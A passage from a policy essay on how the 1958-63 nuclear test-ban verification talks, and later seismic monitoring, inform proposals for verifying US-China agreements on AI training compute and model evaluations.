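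Those odds would deter most governments from a long series of secret tests, though perhaps not from a single one. They also depend heavily on the inspectors. A Stanford Research Institute study during Hardtack II found that inspectors would have a relatively small chance of recovering radioactive debris. If they succeeded only one time in ten, a country could carry out five tests with an 86 per cent chance of escaping detection. Good intelligence about where to look would improve the inspectors' odds, but decoupling could keep a test off the list of events.

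Scientists could help estimate these probabilities, but they could not determine which was acceptable, because that depended on what the Soviet Union could gain from a few secret tests, how much it feared exposure, and how dangerous the arms race would be without a treaty. John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, nevertheless insisted that the quota was a technical question for experts to decide, while the State Department considered it political. According to Jacobson and Stein, many of the American scientists at Technical Working Group II also concluded that the number of inspections was essentially a political question.

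By May 1960 the two sides had agreed on the outline of a treaty. Then a summit in Paris collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. In July the Soviet Union offered to allow three inspections. In March 1961 it was still offering three, and the United States still wanted 20. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. It then withdrew its offer of inspections, arguing that national technical means (monitoring that a state does without entering the other's territory) were enough.

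By then, American research had begun to make the task look easier. In 1962 the US government cut its estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, of which only 10 to 15 would remain unidentified. Under the 30 per cent formula of 1960, that would have meant three to five inspections a year, close to the old Soviet offer. But the United States had removed the magnitude threshold from its proposals that spring, so inspectors would also have had to deal with smaller, more common events.

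The American ambassador, Arthur Dean, told the Soviet side in November 1962 that 8 to 10 inspections might be enough. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, had told Fedorov privately that the United States could lower its figure if the Soviet Union accepted the principle of inspection. Khrushchev apparently understood from these conversations that three would be enough, and persuaded his Council of Ministers to offer that number again. Kennedy replied that he still wanted 8 to 10.

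Accounts of the final gap differ because the two sides were negotiating both the number of automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil and the number of inspections. According to Richards and Zavales, in the talks that ended on 31 January 1963 the United States wanted at least seven stations and the Soviet Union would accept three. At that point the United States wanted eight to ten inspections and the Soviet Union would accept two or three. The United States soon lowered its demand to seven inspections, so the final gap on inspections was also seven against three.

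Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and tried once more for a complete ban. Frank Press, the only seismologist in the American delegation, asked to meet Soviet seismologists but was told they were all away or unavailable. Within days the negotiators turned to a partial treaty, which they initialled on 25 July. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and had no verification provisions. To win the American military's support, Kennedy promised an extensive programme of underground tests. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

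### What seismologists learned later

Romney's estimate of how many earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China seismologists could not tell from 5-kiloton explosions proved far too high. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s the number was approximately zero. Romney had assumed about 20,000 earthquakes a year worldwide of magnitude 4 or above, but the true figure is nearer 7,500. He also thought the Geneva system could reliably detect events only down to magnitude 4 to 4.5, while seismologists now expect a sparser network to detect them down to 3 to 3.5.

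First motion proved unreliable for telling earthquakes from explosions. Comparing surface waves with P-waves worked, because an earthquake produces much stronger surface waves than an explosion with P-waves of the same size. Richards and Zavales say this method was discovered too late to affect the negotiations. But the Berkner panel had listed surface waves among its four promising approaches in January 1959, so scientists had noticed the method but had not developed it in time for the talks.

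Decoupling also proved harder than its advocates had expected. American chemical explosions in salt supported the theory but gave a decoupling factor below 300. By 1965, a later project to build a cavity for an explosion of only 100 tons had spent more than its planned $3.2 million without starting construction.

Richards and Zavales conclude that the Geneva system, which was never built, could have monitored events down to magnitude 3. The United States had wanted monitoring down to magnitude 4, where the signal is ten times stronger. Nobody could have known in 1959 that the system would be this capable, and much of the improvement came from research that the dispute inspired. Before 1960, pure seismology in the United States received about $700,000 a year in national funding. The Berkner panel asked for more than $52 million over two years, and the government funded the seismology the panel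 recommended.

### Why the talks failed

Some critics blamed the scientists of 1958. The political scientist Robert Gilpin argued that they lacked political guidance and made "regrettable errors". Other critics thought the scientists' report was too optimistic about detecting underground tests. Jacobson and Stein consider the technical work about as good as the evidence allowed. They blame the American government for letting scientists in Geneva choose a threshold it should have chosen itself. The government was then committed to one control system and could not easily trade more control posts for fewer inspections.

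Jacobson and Stein emphasise that Eisenhower's administration never decided whether it wanted a test ban. Further research and technical meetings suited both supporters and opponents of a ban because they postponed the decision. But Jacobson and Stein also doubt that the Soviet Union would have accepted inspections it could not control, and they argue that American offers were never generous enough to test this.

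Richards and Zavales give more weight to technical pessimism, arguing that the perceived weakness of seismology helped prevent a complete ban that leaders on both sides apparently favoured. Their argument is convincing for 1959, when the Hardtack data and decoupling turned many Americans against such a treaty. It explains the final failure less well. By 1963 American estimates had improved considerably, but Khrushchev would not accept more than three inspections, and Kennedy doubted that the Senate would accept even the treaty he was proposing.

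### The Group of Scientific Experts

Scientists returned to the problem in 1976, when the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to study international exchanges of seismic data. Governments did not ask the group to decide whether a test ban was verifiable, or to finish within a few weeks. It worked for two decades, including long periods when no test-ban negotiations were under way.

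The group also tested its proposals in joint trials in 1984 and 1991, in which dozens of countries exchanged seismic records and analysed them together. It began a third trial in 1995. Richards and Zavales describe a design for this trial with about 20 arrays of seismometers and 30 single stations. Its designers expected it to detect and locate events down to magnitude 3 to 3.5 in much of Eurasia and North America.

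Governments based the seismic monitoring for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, largely on the group's work. The treaty provides for 170 seismic stations (50 primary and 120 auxiliary), about as many as the experts had proposed in 1958. It also settles the old argument over the veto, because an on-site inspection needs 30 votes in a council of 51 members and no country can block one alone. No such inspection has taken place because the treaty has not entered into force, but most of the stations are running. In October 2006 they detected North Korea's first nuclear test, which had a yield of less than one kiloton.

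## What the precedent offers AI verification talks

Writers on AI governance have borrowed a good deal from the history of the test ban, mostly from the treaties, the seismology or the argument over inspections. They have borrowed very little from the Conference of Experts, and proposals that explicitly call for an AI version of the 1958 meeting seem rare, if any exist.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an early attempt to draw such lessons, compared how states check non-proliferation treaties, limits on American and Russian arsenals, and test bans. The strongest system in each group had no known major failure, although it had faced few known attempts at serious cheating. Earlier, weaker systems did fail. Nuclear inspectors at first focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. The paper recommended developing ways to inspect AI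 chips without exposing their users' secrets. Governments could also set up a limited system early and extend it once they had the political will. Tim Fist, another writer on AI policy, has drawn on the history of seismic monitoring.

### Inspections and espionage

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws more detailed lessons from the test ban, though it does not mention the 1958 conference. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, starts from the final gap of 1963, when Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not figures produced by seismologists. This fits the record, though the American figure had come down from 20 partly because seismologists could explain more of the earthquakes. Daley allows for this, writing that technical evidence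 limits the plausible range and politicians choose within it.

Daley's central claim is that solving one verification problem for AI can make another worse. To find out whether a training run stayed below a limit, a monitor might ask how many chips a state has, how they are connected and how heavily it uses them. The answers would also show how fast that state can mobilise computing power and which sites do national-security work. The state fears revealing this, so it hands over less. Its rival is then less sure that the state is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand a stricter standard of proof, which requires more access and renews the fear of spying.

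AI makes monitoring both more effective and more intrusive. Software that can detect a forbidden run can also infer a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking records, and later software may extract more from the same stored data. Better monitoring can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

During the test ban talks, improvements in seismology weakened the case for inspections on Soviet soil because fewer seismic events looked suspicious. This depended on seismic waves crossing borders. Outside observers can see a data centre's buildings and power supply, but they cannot tell from these what its chips are computing.

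Daley proposes three ways to slow the loop:

- Monitoring should be "filterable", meaning that the inspected side can check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Daley calls it conjecture whether this would work against a hostile state.
- Scientists should test claims about evasion under rules agreed in advance, with disclosed funding and independent replication. In the argument over decoupling, each camp could pick the assumptions about geology and construction that suited it.
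- Joint testing should begin before treaty positions harden. The Group of Scientific Experts did this for seismic monitoring but took two decades, so Daley wants short cycles with results that scientists can revise. They could start as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones.

The last proposal comes closest to a conference of experts, but Daley would have the scientists try the equipment first. The 1958 delegates designed a worldwide system in seven weeks and learned afterwards how well its methods worked.

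### A rule to declare large training runs

Daley's test case is an agreement between the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set threshold of training compute, the computation used to train an AI model. Neither side would have to stop training, but an undeclared run above the threshold would be a violation.

Experts would have to begin with what they are measuring. Training compute (*C*) is the number of chips (*N*), times the operations each can do per second (*r*), times the share of that capacity in use (*u*), times the length of the run in seconds (*t*):

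*C* = *N* × *r* × *u* × *t*

If a developer runs 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40 per cent of capacity for 90 days, they perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in total. A monitor who can only count the chips knows their number and perhaps their speed, but needs records or sensors to determine how much of their capacity was used and for how long.

Even an exact figure for training compute would be only a partial guide to what the finished model can do. In the test-ban talks, magnitude 4.75 corresponded to a much larger bomb in Nevada than in Kazakhstan because the rock was different. Similarly, the capabilities a developer gets from a given amount of compute depend on its algorithms. A developer who learns to get the same result from half the compute can stay under the limit and still build a model the limit was meant to cover. Daley adds that a model can gain new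 capabilities without a new training run by computing for longer when it answers.

Where to set the threshold for monitoring is partly a technical matter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) studies how to monitor activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, but suggests that a threshold of hundreds of thousands might be more practical, since leading developers were already near that scale in early 2025. A higher threshold means fewer sites to monitor but lets larger secret runs go unnoticed. Scientists can describe that trade-off, but only governments can decide how large a secret run they could tolerate. Washington never gave its 1958 delegates a comparable figure. Governments that will not name one in advance could at least ask for several verification designs, with the cost and intrusiveness of each, and choose among them.

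Baker and colleagues describe six methods that such designs could combine.

| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of what they run | Unsolved technical problems; a state may not trust the supplier |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared use | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
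| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether declared work adds up to the total | Analysts need separate, trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries may be unable to check the evidence |

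These methods have to establish that declared computing was what the developer said it was and that nobody did large-scale computing in secret. Ruling out secret computing requires accounting for all the work at known data centres and finding any hidden ones. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheater will exploit whichever part of the system is weakest. If monitors would catch 90 per cent of false declarations but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, a cheater would choose a hidden data centre and face a 30 per cent chance of being caught.

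Combining several methods would make a secret run harder to miss, but it would also produce more false alarms. If each of the six methods had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a secret run, and they were fully independent, the chance that all six would miss it is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent. If each method also had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging an honest data centre in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm at that centre would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. With 100 honest data centres, monitors would wrongly flag about 26 of them a year, the counterpart of the unidentified earthquakes of 1958. These rates are invented, and measuring the real ones would be a large part of the experts' work. The experts would also have to check whether the methods are independent, because a government that can frighten its engineers into silence might defeat both the whistleblower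 programme and the interviews.

A cheater could build a secret cluster, split one run among several companies or countries, or hide work within the measurement error. If sensors at a site with 100,000 chips are accurate to 5 per cent, the work of 5,000 chips could go undetected. In 90 days, at the rates used above, those chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer could hide ten times as much across ten such sites if it could train one model across them. The 1958 experts dismissed large cavities because of a mistaken calculation, so it would be sensible to have a team attempt these evasions on real machines.

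Inspecting data centres for an AI agreement would be more intrusive than inspection under a test ban. Inspectors looking for a secret explosion would have searched the countryside for tunnels and drilled for debris. The machines that AI inspectors want to examine may also be running commercial products and military programmes. Baker and colleagues propose using devices vetted by both sides to analyse the data confidentially. They think each technical obstacle has a plausible solution, but many of the devices do not exist yet or have had no serious testing. The methods that rely on people could start much sooner.

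The speed of detection also matters. Daley notes that monitors who discover a forbidden run only after the developer has finished and copied the model have learned something but given no warning. Scientists testing these methods would therefore have to report how long each took, as well as how often it worked.

### Testing what a model can do

AI evaluation means testing what a model can do or tends to do. A rule might require tests for dangerous abilities before release. Checking compliance with such a rule is a separate problem from measuring compute, because test results depend heavily on how testers run the tests.

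Suppose a model scores 70 per cent on a reasoning test with the standard setup and 95 per cent with a setup adapted to that model. If a treaty set a limit of 80 per cent, whether the model exceeded it would depend on the setup used.

The seismologists of 1959 had a similar argument over which seismometers counted. AI scientists could avoid some of this by fixing the setup, the tools a model may use and the number of attempts. But a low score under fixed conditions may mean that the testers have not found the best way to use the model, so a rule about danger should also count the best result that a capable team can get. Experts could agree on how to look for that result and how often to repeat the search. Any list of scores they agreed on could soon be out of date. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, humans could solve all its environments and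 frontier models scored under 1 per cent. A limit of 50 per cent would have looked remote then, but the drafters of a treaty meant to last for years could not assume it would stay remote.

Good tests would not be enough either. Baker and colleagues point out that a state with a perfect set of evaluations could still be unable to run them confidentially, or could be unaware of a hidden model. A dishonest developer might also recognise the tests and rig the answers.

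### From Geneva to Shenzhen

When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats, which made a detailed technical discussion difficult. The 1958 delegations had a milder mismatch of the same kind. The Soviet members included a senior diplomat, while the American members were all physicists.

The two governments tried again in September 2026, this time within their trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who both run economic policy, led the two sides, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn).

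Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) dates the next round to November, while the White House wording in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) was "by November 2026".

On 10 November Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That work would suit scientists. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that a week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident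 channel or what would happen after an alert.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent considered this one of the trip's main achievements, and mentions no separate session of the dialogue. So it is unclear whether the promised November round took place, who attended if it did, and whether anyone exchanged testing methods.

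The military pledge could also use technical work. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the pledge would operate. It would probably be harder to check than a limit on compute, because a state could remove the human from a decision by changing software, without new buildings or chips that others might notice.

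### Exchange, talks or a treaty

People who favour technical contact between the two countries disagree about where it should lead. MacCarthy and Schonander, who write on technology policy, support technical exchange without negotiation. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, supports talks that need not end in a signed agreement. Either approach would avoid a repeat of the 1958 dispute over whether the experts' agreement committed their governments, but nobody would be obliged to use the results.

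Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California want verification research that leads to a treaty. So do participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between prominent Western and Chinese scientists. In Venice in 2024, they called for international funds for research on AI safety and verification. These meetings already have the mix of nationalities that a conference of experts would need, but the scientists have no instructions from their governments and cannot give one another access to data centres.

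The history of the Group of Scientific Experts suggests that the two camps are closer than they sound. The Group did not wait for negotiations, and its results still went into a treaty. An exchange on AI verification could likewise begin with no promise of a treaty and still produce the measurements a treaty would need. It would have to include experiments, because discussing good practice alone would leave the error rates unknown.

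### How far the comparison holds

Seismic waves obey the same laws everywhere, and anyone with a seismometer can record them. The leading AI models are company secrets, and their training leaves no comparable trace abroad. This difference is serious, but the seismologists did not share everything either. In 1958 their case rested on one American explosion, and a year later the Americans had to test the two sides' seismometers side by side. AI scientists could run similar tests with openly available models and commercial chips, on a small cluster that both sides could examine. They would learn how well a network tap works without either side revealing its best model, but they would still have to show that the result held for secret hardware.

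Governments controlled the bomb laboratories in 1958, while companies build most of the leading AI models today. Daley expects AI laboratories, cloud providers and chip makers, which all have secrets to protect, to carry out much of any agreement. National law can oblige them to cooperate, and Baker notes that nuclear agreements already restrict companies as well as governments. Choosing the experts may be harder, because the engineers who know the hardware best work for firms that would gain or lose from the findings. Weapons scientists had comparable interests in 1958, and the US government tried to balance its delegation by picking members with different views on a test ban. An AI delegation would also need independent scientists with enough access to check what company engineers told them.

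The speed of AI is a stronger reason for doubt, since a report on model abilities could be obsolete before diplomats read it. But the 1958 findings lasted less than five months, even though only knowledge of the physics had changed. Scheduling revisions from the start would help in both cases. It would also help to put more weight on measuring chips and power, which change more slowly than test scores.

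None of this helps much if one side does not want an agreement. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After Shenzhen, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead, and the same week the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips. Daley concedes that the leading country has no incentive to accept monitoring if a large enough lead brings a lasting and decisive advantage.

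Daley answers that agreeing to a declaration rule is a smaller commitment than agreeing to restraint. Both countries could keep training larger models, and each would get warning of what the other was doing. That could appeal to a leader who is unsure of staying ahead. Scientists can also start before their governments have decided, as they did in 1958. But governments could then use the technical work to put off the decision, as Eisenhower's administration did. A government that expected to win the AI race would have a strong reason to prolong the experts' talks.
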